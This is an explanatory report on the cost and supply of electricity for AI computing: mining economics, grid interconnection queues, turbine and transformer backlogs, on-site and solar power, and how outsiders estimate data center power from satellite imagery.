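Electricity became the main cost in one kind of computing, Bitcoin mining, in which machines repeat a single calculation billions of times to compete for newly issued coins and transaction fees. Since 2013, most miners have used chips that can do nothing else. At first, electricity cost little compared with the chips, whose price miners had to earn back within a few months, so *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) leaves it out of its calculations.

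By 2016, electricity had become the larger cost of Bitcoin mining. Qin and colleagues compared the yearly electricity cost of machines from Bitmain, a leading manufacturer, with their annualized purchase price. For models released from 2016 onward, electricity averaged 60% of the total. They assumed a price of about 5 cents per kWh and a machine life of a year and a half, based on interviews with miners. If the machines lasted three years, the share would be about 75%. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) implies a share of 80% to 90%, but that relies on a guess about hardware costs. None of these figures includes buildings or staff.

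A more recent survey of 49 mining companies found that electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs, at a median price of 4.5 cents per kWh (Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, in *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*). Cash operating costs exclude the purchase of machines, so this figure is not electricity's share of total cost.

Mining hardware is cheap per watt. One common machine, the Antminer S21, draws 3,290 watts and uses about $1,729 of electricity a year at 6 cents per kWh, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S21*. During an industry slump, sellers offered machines of this type for around $7 per terahash per second, the unit of mining speed (Traders Union's *Bitmain discounts S19 and S21 rigs amid market turmoil*). At that price, an S21 would cost about $1,300, less than a year of its electricity. That is 40 cents per watt, compared with $24 for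 the AI site. These were clearance prices, but the gap would still be very large if the normal price were several times higher.

Part of the reason is that mining machines are worth running for longer than they used to be. In 2013 the total computing rate of all miners grew more than 400-fold, so a machine's share of the rewards fell to almost nothing within a year. In 2024 the total grew by 59%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which ran the survey. An older machine can now stay profitable for years if its owner has cheap power.

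Mining machines sell for low prices because of what buyers can afford, not because of competition among manufacturers. Neumueller and colleagues found that the largest manufacturer had 82% of the market and the top three had more than 99%, so the business is about as concentrated as the one for AI chips. But the number of new bitcoins does not depend on how much computing miners do, so each additional machine takes income from the others. Miners keep adding machines until little is left after the electricity bill. At the time of Hashrate Index's figures, an S21 earned about $2,680 a year, or $1.55 for every dollar of electricity. That left its owner $950 a year after electricity, so a manufacturer could not charge much for the machine.

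AI computing earns far more than cryptocurrency mining for the electricity it uses. At the list prices that Carpinelli and colleagues found, a rack of Nvidia GB200 chips brings in more than $60 for every dollar of electricity. Cloud companies can therefore afford expensive chips, and Nvidia can charge high prices for them. AI computing would resemble mining if so many companies sold it that its price fell most of the way to the cost of electricity. Chip prices would then have to fall too, because buyers would have little money left for chips.

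## Does power supply limit how much AI computing is built?

Since at least 2025, a power shortage has slowed American companies in putting AI chips to work. It probably doesn't permanently limit how many chips they can run, because a company that can afford the chips can also afford unusually expensive electricity. By the autumn of 2026 chips were scarce too, and this may have limited companies more than the power shortage did.

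### What another kilowatt-hour is worth

An input's scarcity value is the extra income one more unit would bring. It can far exceed the input's price when buyers can't get more at that price.

AI developers pay roughly $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of computing, according to Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, interview, March 2026). If Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site were finished and full of chips but had no electricity, the 7.1 billion kWh it needs each year would let it earn that $10 billion. Each kilowatt-hour would therefore be worth about $1.40 to the owner, 17 times the price of 8.34 cents.

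The figure is much lower for a company that hasn't bought anything yet. It would have to spend about $7.9 billion a year on everything except electricity, which leaves $2.1 billion for electricity, or 30 cents per kWh. That is still more than three times electricity's price.

Expensive power therefore deters few buyers. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and AI companies were by then signing two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. That margin would cover a very large rise in the price of power. His SemiAnalysis colleagues Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and others conclude in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that any amount of power an AI developer secures is "actually worth billions".

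### The cost of waiting

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, builds this reasoning into the price of electricity. The usual measure of what a power source costs divides the expense of building and running it by the electricity it delivers over its life. The researchers add the rent that chips could have earned while the power system was under construction:

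speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of the power system + rental value of idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount future costs and future electricity by 7% a year. They value an hour of idle chip time at $2.40, a market index price for H100 rentals in May 2025. They argue that a company that can't get at least that much from using the chip itself should rent it out.

For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the value of a year's delay is:

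100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

The researchers assume that a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average, so the servers containing these GPUs draw about 91 megawatts. At Epoch AI's PUE and electricity price, the site's annual electricity bill would be about $76 million. One year of delay therefore costs as much as 28 years of electricity. With the paper's discount rate and 27-year horizon, each extra year of waiting adds roughly 25 cents to the speed-adjusted cost of a kilowatt-hour.

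The researchers compare four ways to power such a site at more than 4,000 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid solar farms with batteries, one using alternating current and the other direct current. Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the direct-current design needs no inverters and loses less energy in conversion. It costs 18% less on average than the alternating-current one. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, it supplies electricity for 27 cents per kWh, compared with 33 cents for the alternating-current design.

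Before any adjustment for speed, the grid is usually the cheapest of the four. The adjustment reverses the ranking in most places.

| Power source | Assumed wait | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 years | None | None |
| Gas with diesel backup | About 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
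| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

The grid remains the better option where it is both cheap and relatively quick to connect to. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kWh and the assumed wait for a connection is three years. Power is more expensive in Maine, but the grid is still the better option there because the state has poor sunshine and the shortest wait in the country. The grid is not the better option in upstate New York, where the sunshine is no better than Maine's but the wait is longer.

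The same method shows how much reliability is worth buying. Raising the share of hours in which the site has full power from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing. That exceeds the cost of the additional panels and batteries in every American climate zone the researchers tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about a tenth as much, which is less than it costs in every zone tested.

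The model's most questionable assumption is that chips sit idle for the whole construction period, which can be as long as five years for some grid connections. A real company would order most of its chips to arrive when the power does. It would lose only the profit on the delayed computing, which is about $1.00 an hour if an H100 rents for $2.40 and costs $1.40 to own and run. The researchers calculate that, at the median location, direct-current solar is preferable to the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. At $1.00, the grid would therefore be the better choice in more than half of the country. But a developer racing its competitors may value an hour of computing at far more than the market rent.

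Several other simplifications favor solar. Some of the direct-current safety equipment is not yet on the market, and nobody has shown that the whole system works at 100 megawatts or more. The model uses a typical year's weather, although the worst run of cloudy days largely determines how many batteries a site needs. It also assumes that developers can acquire hundreds or thousands of acres without delay. However, the model favors the grid by leaving out the cost of new substations and lines. Its waiting times for grid connections are based on power plants, not data centers.

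The researchers also leave out several options that developers use. They model gas turbines but not piston engines or fuel cells, which can arrive sooner. They also don't consider a site that starts on its own generators and joins the grid later, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say is the plan at most sites with on-site generation. The exact percentages for solar therefore deserve little confidence. The finding that a year's delay outweighs a large difference in electricity prices is much more reliable, because it holds even if the delay costs only $1.00 per chip-hour. At that rate, a year's delay for 100,000 GPUs would cost about $880 million, more than eleven times the annual electricity bill.

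### The case that power is the limit

The best-known evidence comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. When asked on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 whether the industry might soon have too much computing capacity, he said the biggest problem was power, and that a company without it could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He said Microsoft was already in this situation.

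But Nadella was more specific about what he lacked. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying, "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A warm shell is a finished building with power and water already connected. A company can be short of these because the region has too few power plants, the utility hasn't built a line, or the builders are late. His remark is good evidence that Microsoft had more chips than places to put them, but not that the country was short of electricity.

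The think tank CSIS argues that the United States is short of power, at least when demand peaks. The nameplate capacity of American power plants, meaning their maximum output under ideal conditions, grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of the analysis, to 1,318 GW. But grid planners count only the capacity they can rely on at peak demand. Using percentages from PJM, the largest American grid operator, CSIS counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity but only 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Because wind and solar replaced coal, the total capacity that planners can rely on has stayed flat since 2010 and may have fallen. This did little harm while demand was also flat.

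SemiAnalysis also finds, in more recent data, that power supply is falling behind demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all users, while data centers alone will add 21 GW of demand in 2026. They expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured 14.4% more capacity than expected peak demand, well below its target of 20%.

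Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, projected that American AI would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028 and called meeting that need "a significant challenge". NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames a shortage of electrical equipment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects, and SemiAnalysis considers many headlines about delays overblown.

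Many of the people who talk about a power shortage have something to gain from it. Developers that want faster permits have a reason to stress the shortage, and so do companies that make generators. In Latitude Media's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck*, the host Shayle Kann says he thinks the bottleneck is real but that listeners should consider each speaker's incentives. Nadella's remark is more persuasive than most because it was awkward for Microsoft, which had paid for chips that were earning nothing.

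### Why a shortage on the grid may not limit AI

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. This is compatible with CSIS's finding that the country has effectively no spare capacity, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time.

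A data center that could cut its power use during peak hours would need much less new capacity. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at those times, reducing their annual consumption by 0.25%. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives a range of 76 to 126 GW for users able to pause for a few hours at a time. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost a one-gigawatt site about $25 million in rent, compared with $10 billion for a year's delay. Companies have been slow to do this despite the incentive. Ostrovsky points to unsolved technical problems, and Patel says the necessary regulation is not easy.

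Companies can also bypass the grid, as xAI did at its first data center in Memphis. Both sides cite this example as evidence. CSIS notes that xAI rented mobile gas generators, whose power costs far more than a large plant's, because the wait for the grid was too long. Ostrovsky instead takes xAI's opening of the 140-megawatt data center in 122 days as a sign that operators willing to pay for chips can usually find power. An Epoch AI newsletter had likewise argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

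Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment in all. According to Patel, data centers can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines and fuel cells, as well as solar panels with batteries. Some of these cost more than twice as much to build as an efficient gas plant, but Patel says the extra expense adds only a few cents to the hourly cost of a GPU. He expects each type to supply tens of gigawatts and all of them together to supply hundreds.

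Events since then have partly supported him. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that getting around the turbine shortage had been far easier than many people feared, and that more turbines were appearing on the resale market. They forecast that well over half of new American data centers will use on-site generation from 2028. So although they expect the grid to run out of spare capacity in 2027, they also expect data centers to add 84 GW in 2030, four times as much as in 2026. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* similarly concludes that demand will be met despite the grid's limits, though suppliers that can deliver power quickly will be able to charge a premium.

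Power could still limit the size of a single site. Ostrovsky expects that training one leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can produce only about 7 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how developers could instead divide a 10 GW training run among about a dozen sites. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results over fiber-optic cables before updating the model. Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to dividing training runs this way.

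### Lithography machines and memory

Patel predicts that chips will again be the main limit by 2028 or 2029, because the machines that make them are harder to produce than power equipment. Advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML, the only manufacturer, makes about 70 a year and will make little more than 100 a year by 2030, according to Patel.

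He estimates how many machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. A gigawatt requires about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic chips, 6,000 wafers of an older type and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. Each of the most advanced wafers goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring this to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 passes a year.
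4. Supplying one gigawatt a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center they supply costs roughly $50 billion, and they can supply another one the next year. EUV machines could thus become a binding constraint despite being a tiny part of the cost, as people also argue about electricity. But electricity supply can respond faster because it has many sources, some of them quick to install, while each EUV machine depends on mirrors and light sources that only a few highly specialized suppliers can make.

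Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for American data centers in 2030 would need at most about 290 of them. The rest would have to supply every other country and all the world's phones and personal computers. EUV machines would therefore become the limit only if demand for AI grew enormously or chipmakers kept much of their capacity for other products. Patel's estimate also ignores future improvements in the machines' speed, which would let them make more chips.

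### Which is scarcer now?

Chips were in short supply in the autumn of 2026, so power wasn't the only limit on AI computing. If it had been, companies would have stopped ordering chips that they couldn't plug in, and Nvidia would have had chips to spare. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated global production of its chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. Computing hardware costs $24 per watt at Epoch AI's site, and at that rate $100 billion would equip about 4 GW of data centers. The true number would be higher because only part of the $24 goes to Nvidia.

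Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, and customers who expect a shortage may order more than they need. But other evidence also suggests that chips are scarce. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, were restricting companies' access to GPUs. Patel said in March that memory makers were raising prices sharply, and that Google couldn't get enough of its own chips to fill its data centers and was installing Nvidia's as well.

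Finished data centers are not standing empty, and some companies pay extra for quick power, so chips are not the only shortage either. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes data center projects held up by permits and by shortages of equipment and labor. Patel also reported construction delays at sites for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller cloud companies, and called labor a "humongous constraint".

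Chips and power can both be in short supply at once because companies need chips and powered buildings in matching amounts, order them years ahead and often guess wrong. Microsoft had too many chips for its buildings in 2025, while Google had too few of its own chips a few months later. High rents for computing don't show whether chips or power is scarcer, since a shortage of either would raise them. The worldwide limit seems to have moved from power toward chips and memory during 2026, though power supply still determines when many American sites can open.

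### Cooling and water

There is little evidence that cooling or water has ever limited the total amount of AI computing. The closest is Nadella's remark, which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* interprets as describing a shortage of data centers with enough power and water, but in the passage that Tom's Hardware quotes, he mentions only power and buildings. Patel says plumbers are in short supply, but expects companies to need fewer of them as factories start to deliver preassembled cooling systems.

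Lack of water can rule out a site or design, but companies can often solve a cooling problem with more equipment and more electricity. In cold regions, outside air provides much of the cooling. Hot, humid places need chillers, which are mechanical refrigeration systems that use a lot of power. Cooling therefore limits computing mainly by using power that could otherwise run chips.

This makes efficient cooling worth more than the electricity it saves. The Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley researchers allow 131 megawatts for their site with 100,000 GPUs, which implies a PUE of about 1.17 in the hottest hours. If better cooling lowered that to 1.10, the same power supply could run about 6,700 more GPUs. Renting them out at $2.40 an hour each would bring in about $140 million a year before subtracting the cost of buying them, nearly twice the original site's electricity bill.

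## How quickly can a new AI data center get power?

An AI data center in the United States can have power in about four months if its owner brings in generators. A grid connection that needs a new high-voltage line can take more than six years. Energy infrastructure is therefore slow to build for the shared grid, but much less so for a single site whose owner will pay extra.

### Connecting to the grid

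A data center that draws more than about 20 megawatts usually connects directly to the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power around a region. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, from an American energy nonprofit, describes the usual procedure:

1. The developer and the local utility send a request to the company that owns the transmission lines. It gives the site's location, its size in megawatts and the date it needs power.
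2. The line owner does a feasibility study, which gives a rough cost and schedule based on engineers' judgment.
3. If the developer pays to continue, the line owner does a system impact study. Engineers simulate the grid with the data center added at difficult times, such as the summer peak, to determine what has to be built and who is responsible for the cost.
4. In a facilities study, engineers turn those findings into construction plans, equipment specifications and a firmer price.
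5. The developer decides whether to sign an interconnection agreement, and often has to post a large financial guarantee.
6. The utility builds the upgrades while the developer installs its own electrical equipment. After final tests, the site can draw power.

The details vary by region. In New York, for example, the state's grid operator issues the system impact study. Even after the facilities study, late in the process, the cost may turn out 30% higher or 15% lower than the estimate, according to National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*.

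Several parties control a data center's connection to the grid. The owner of the power lines determines what upgrades the grid needs, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. The developer normally pays for the link to the nearest substation, while all customers usually share the cost of upgrades deeper in the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves how regions divide those shared costs, and state commissions approve each customer class's share.

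Construction usually takes longer than the studies. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the example of American Transmission Company, which owns lines in the upper Midwest. The company expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months and any line extension to take another 18 to 60. A data center that needs an extension would therefore wait 2 to 6.5 years, while one that can use existing lines may wait only months.

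### Two different queues

Reports of long waits to connect to the grid are often about power plants, which join a different queue from large users such as data centers. The table lists the two separately.

| Who is waiting | Where | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large user | Areas with a regional grid operator | Studies only | 6–24 months |
| Large user | Traditional utilities elsewhere | Studies only | 3–12 months |
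| Large user | Electric cooperatives | Studies only | 6–18 months |
| Power plant | Maine | Request to operation | About 2.5 years |
| Power plant | East Texas and Georgia | Request to operation | About 3 years |
| Power plant | United States, median | Request to operation | More than 4 years |
| Power plant | PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | Request to operation | More than 8 years |

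The figures for large users come from ESIG, an association of grid engineers. Those for power plants come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* and, for the last two rows, from the Compute Law Blog, which cites Berkeley Lab and RMI. Kahrl and Frick point out that most utilities and line owners don't publish their queues for large users, so we can't compare those users' complete waits across regions as well.

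The queue to connect power plants to the grid is slow partly because so many projects drop out. According to Works in Progress, developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. When a project withdraws, the grid operator may have to repeat the studies of projects behind it in the queue, since those studies assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm was already running.

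Data centers don't have to go through this queue unless they bring their own power plants. But the studies for large users don't cover whether a region has enough generation, so a data center can complete every step above and still depend on power plants that are waiting to be connected.

The queue for large users also contains many projects that will never be built. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, had requests from data centers for 293 GW at the end of September, almost nine times its record peak demand. Texas now sorts large customers before studying their requests, and Oncor submitted only 45 GW to that process. The state's grid operator provisionally accepted 24 GW of that as base load, including 10 GW already running, and set aside the other 21 GW for study. An audit in December 2026 will check the information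 developers gave Oncor.

James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, blames speculation by developers for the inflated queues, especially in Texas (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His view is somewhat credible because a company that sells electricity has little reason to understate demand.

Grid operators are trying to shorten the process. In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it study large users and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). This would shorten the studies but not the construction that follows.

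### Waiting for equipment

The main power equipment takes longer to arrive than a data center takes to build. The next table compares these delivery times with the three to five years a chip factory usually takes.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data center | 1–2 years |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | Often two years or more |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to more than 3 years |
| Chip factory | 3–5 years |
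| Large gas turbine | 3–7 years |
| High-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more |

Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. The largest, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reports that some orders take more than three years. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* attributes delays in building transmission lines to permits, routing, environmental review and lawsuits.

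Transmission lines take longer to build than a chip factory, transformers usually take less time, and turbines can take about as long or longer. These times measure different things, since a turbine takes years to arrive mostly because other customers ordered first. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 116 GW in the summer of 2026 and shipped 3 GW in a quarter. At that pace, it would need almost ten years to clear the backlog. The company is offering delivery in 2031, so it must expect to produce much more or to lose some of the reservations.

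Its two main competitors had backlogs of 69 GW and 35 GW. One of them, Siemens Energy, also plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). That may be too late to prevent a worse shortage. A Johns Hopkins University study found that supplies of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (described in Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

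### Generators at the site

xAI's first data center in Memphis is the best-known case of a company that didn't wait. Works in Progress reports that the site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it came online in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. This is how the company could open a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days.

According to Ostrovsky, xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. A company that fitted pollution controls and obtained every permit first would probably need more than 122 days.

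On-site gas power is expensive at a small scale. *Speed-to-Power* puts the cost at 25 to 30 cents per kWh for a plant of 10 to 20 megawatts that uses turbines derived from aircraft engines. Large plants with more efficient turbines produce power for not much more than the grid price, but those turbines have the longest waits. If Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site paid 25 to 30 cents per kWh for all its electricity, its total yearly cost would rise by 14% to 18%. The extra cost would be large, but much smaller than the value of the computing the site would lose by opening a year late.

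Analysts disagree about whether on-site power will solve the industry's problem. ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints* reports Wood Mackenzie's view that it isn't working, because these projects face their own huge technical and regulatory obstacles. SemiAnalysis expects most new American data centers to use on-site generation from 2028. xAI has shown that a company can install it quickly at one site, but this is weaker evidence about whether hundreds of sites could do so at once.

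### Solar panels and batteries

A solar farm with enough batteries to run a data center takes about two years to permit and build, according to *Speed-to-Power*, which checked this estimate with people in the industry. The cost depends heavily on the weather. *Speed-to-Power* compares two sites that get about the same amount of sunshine over a year, and power costs 21 cents per kWh at the one in Colorado but 61 cents at the one in foggy northern California. The difference comes from the worst five days of the year. Solar is therefore a quick alternative to the grid mainly in the dry Southwest and interior West, unless the site can use another source during long cloudy spells.

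### Sites that already have a connection

Developers can also take over industrial sites. xAI put its Memphis data center in a former appliance factory, so it didn't have to construct a building. But an old factory may have far less power than an AI data center needs. The grid supply at the Memphis site was only 8 megawatts.

Bitcoin mines are more promising because they already use large amounts of electricity for computing. In 2024, the mining company Core Scientific agreed to convert some of its sites for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Such deals make sense for both sides because AI computing earns many times more than mining per dollar of electricity. The new tenant still has to pay for better cooling, networks and backup power, and installing them takes time. The sites are limited in number, and few have close to a gigawatt of power.

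### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities normally offer large users firm service, which means they build enough capacity to supply the customer at every hour of the year. A data center that agreed to cut its use when the grid is strained could connect before grid upgrades were finished. Cutting yearly consumption by 0.25%, which could free up 76 GW, is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44.

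Texas already connects power plants on similar terms. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why plants get through the queue faster there than elsewhere. The idea is newer for large users. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has approved a service of this kind in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. As first proposed, the service would let a data center start early, with its power use limited to levels set by a study, and require it to move to firm service within five years. Under a separate federal proposal, studies would take about 60 days for users that accept interruptions, according to the Compute Law Blog.

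Interruptions under these arrangements may exceed 22 hours. Kahrl and Frick explain that under a permanent non-firm service, the utility would not plan any capacity for the customer, and there would be no limit on how often or how long it could cut the supply. A developer would then need batteries or generators, which would bring back some of the cost and delay it was trying to avoid. The 76 GW is a national total, so a particular site may still need a new line.

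A simpler option is to connect in stages. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 20-megawatt customer that takes 10 megawatts immediately and the rest two years later, once the utility has upgraded a substation. Because developers fill large campuses one building at a time, they may lose little by waiting for the rest of the power.

### Several sites, or orbit

Dividing a training run among several sites also makes the power easier to get. In Epoch AI's example, a 10 GW run is split among about a dozen sites that each need roughly 0.8 GW. Utilities already know how to build connections of that size, and the developer can start with whichever sites are ready. Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total power or the number of chips it needs, and it makes training more complicated.

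Data centers in orbit would avoid the grid by running on solar power. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Knowledge Problem calls the idea speculative, and a project at this stage cannot relieve a power shortage in the next few years. Even if the satellites work, Google would still have to show that it can launch and cool large numbers of chips at a reasonable cost.

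### How fast developers build, and how often they are late

AI data centers are growing quickly despite these obstacles. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Knowledge Problem estimates that a large data center takes 18 to 24 months to design and build. When Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate when large campuses open, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing.

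Planned capacity is growing even faster than built capacity. Stargate, the $500 billion program led by OpenAI and SoftBank, had 0.3 GW running at Abilene, Texas, in April 2026 and six other American sites under construction. Its developers plan to have more than 9 GW by 2029, which would require adding more than 2 GW a year on average, about seven times the capacity running that April.

Many projects miss their announced dates. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers due to open that year, needing 16 GW in total, and estimated that 30% to 50% of them would be late (Hiar (2026), *Data center construction delays grow*). Up to 11 GW of the capacity planned for the year showed no sign of construction (Axios (2026), *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a site started in March 2026 would open between March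 and September 2027. The share of capacity that is late could therefore be higher than the 30% to 50% Sightline estimated for projects.

In a similar later forecast, Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online as planned (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Martucci names local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment as the main threats, so a late opening does not necessarily indicate a power shortage. Some of the projects that don't come online as planned were probably never serious.

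### What money can speed up

A developer can't do much to speed up a new transmission line, because permits, reviews and disputes over the route take most of the time. But it can avoid needing one by building near existing lines or generating its own power. An off-grid gas plant still needs transformers, but not the very large ones that connect a power plant to the high-voltage grid.

Spending more on turbines and transformers mostly gets a buyer an earlier place in the queue. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with the electricity they will produce. Because Chevron could afford to order before it had a customer, Microsoft's wait is about two years shorter. Buyers can also outbid each other. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities have to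 compete for transformers with data center developers who can pay a premium for speed, and that the extra cost ends up on household electricity bills. Until manufacturers expand, buyers who get equipment sooner do so partly by making others wait longer.

Local consent is harder to get. Latitude Media reports that opposition held up $98 billion of data center projects in 11 states between March and June 2025, and that such delays are canceling out the time developers save through new power arrangements. Generators can increase opposition because they bring noise and pollution to a site that might otherwise have had only a power line.

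## Can outsiders detect AI computing from its power use?

Anyone who can buy satellite images can find a large AI data center and estimate how much power it can use. To find a few dozen chips in an ordinary building, they would need records that only electric utilities have. To tell whether a known site is training a model, they would need a meter on its power supply that takes rapid readings. Power measurements don't show who is using the chips or what their models can do.

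### Large sites

Few large data centers are secret, since they need permits and often provoke local opposition. Epoch AI keeps a public database of 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 GW in total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers hear of new sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

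A data center can look much like a warehouse or factory from above. Epoch AI recognizes one by the combination of cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation.

The cooling units also show how big the site is, because a site that uses more power has more heat to remove. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type and on the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

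power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) at peak load gives the power of the whole facility. This PUE is usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling by a standard industry formula.

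Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center that uses them for backup normally needs an air quality permit, which lists their number and size. Companies also sometimes disclose a site's power capacity or number of chips. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on different kinds of evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

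Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 70 and 140. This may be a little optimistic, because Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to some of the values it used to check it, and it knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Other researchers may therefore find such mistakes hard to catch.

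Cooling equipment shows how much power a site can use, but average consumption is typically only 60% to 80% of that maximum. Infrared images may help show whether a site is running, because chips that work around the clock keep a building's temperature within a narrow range (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of detection methods).

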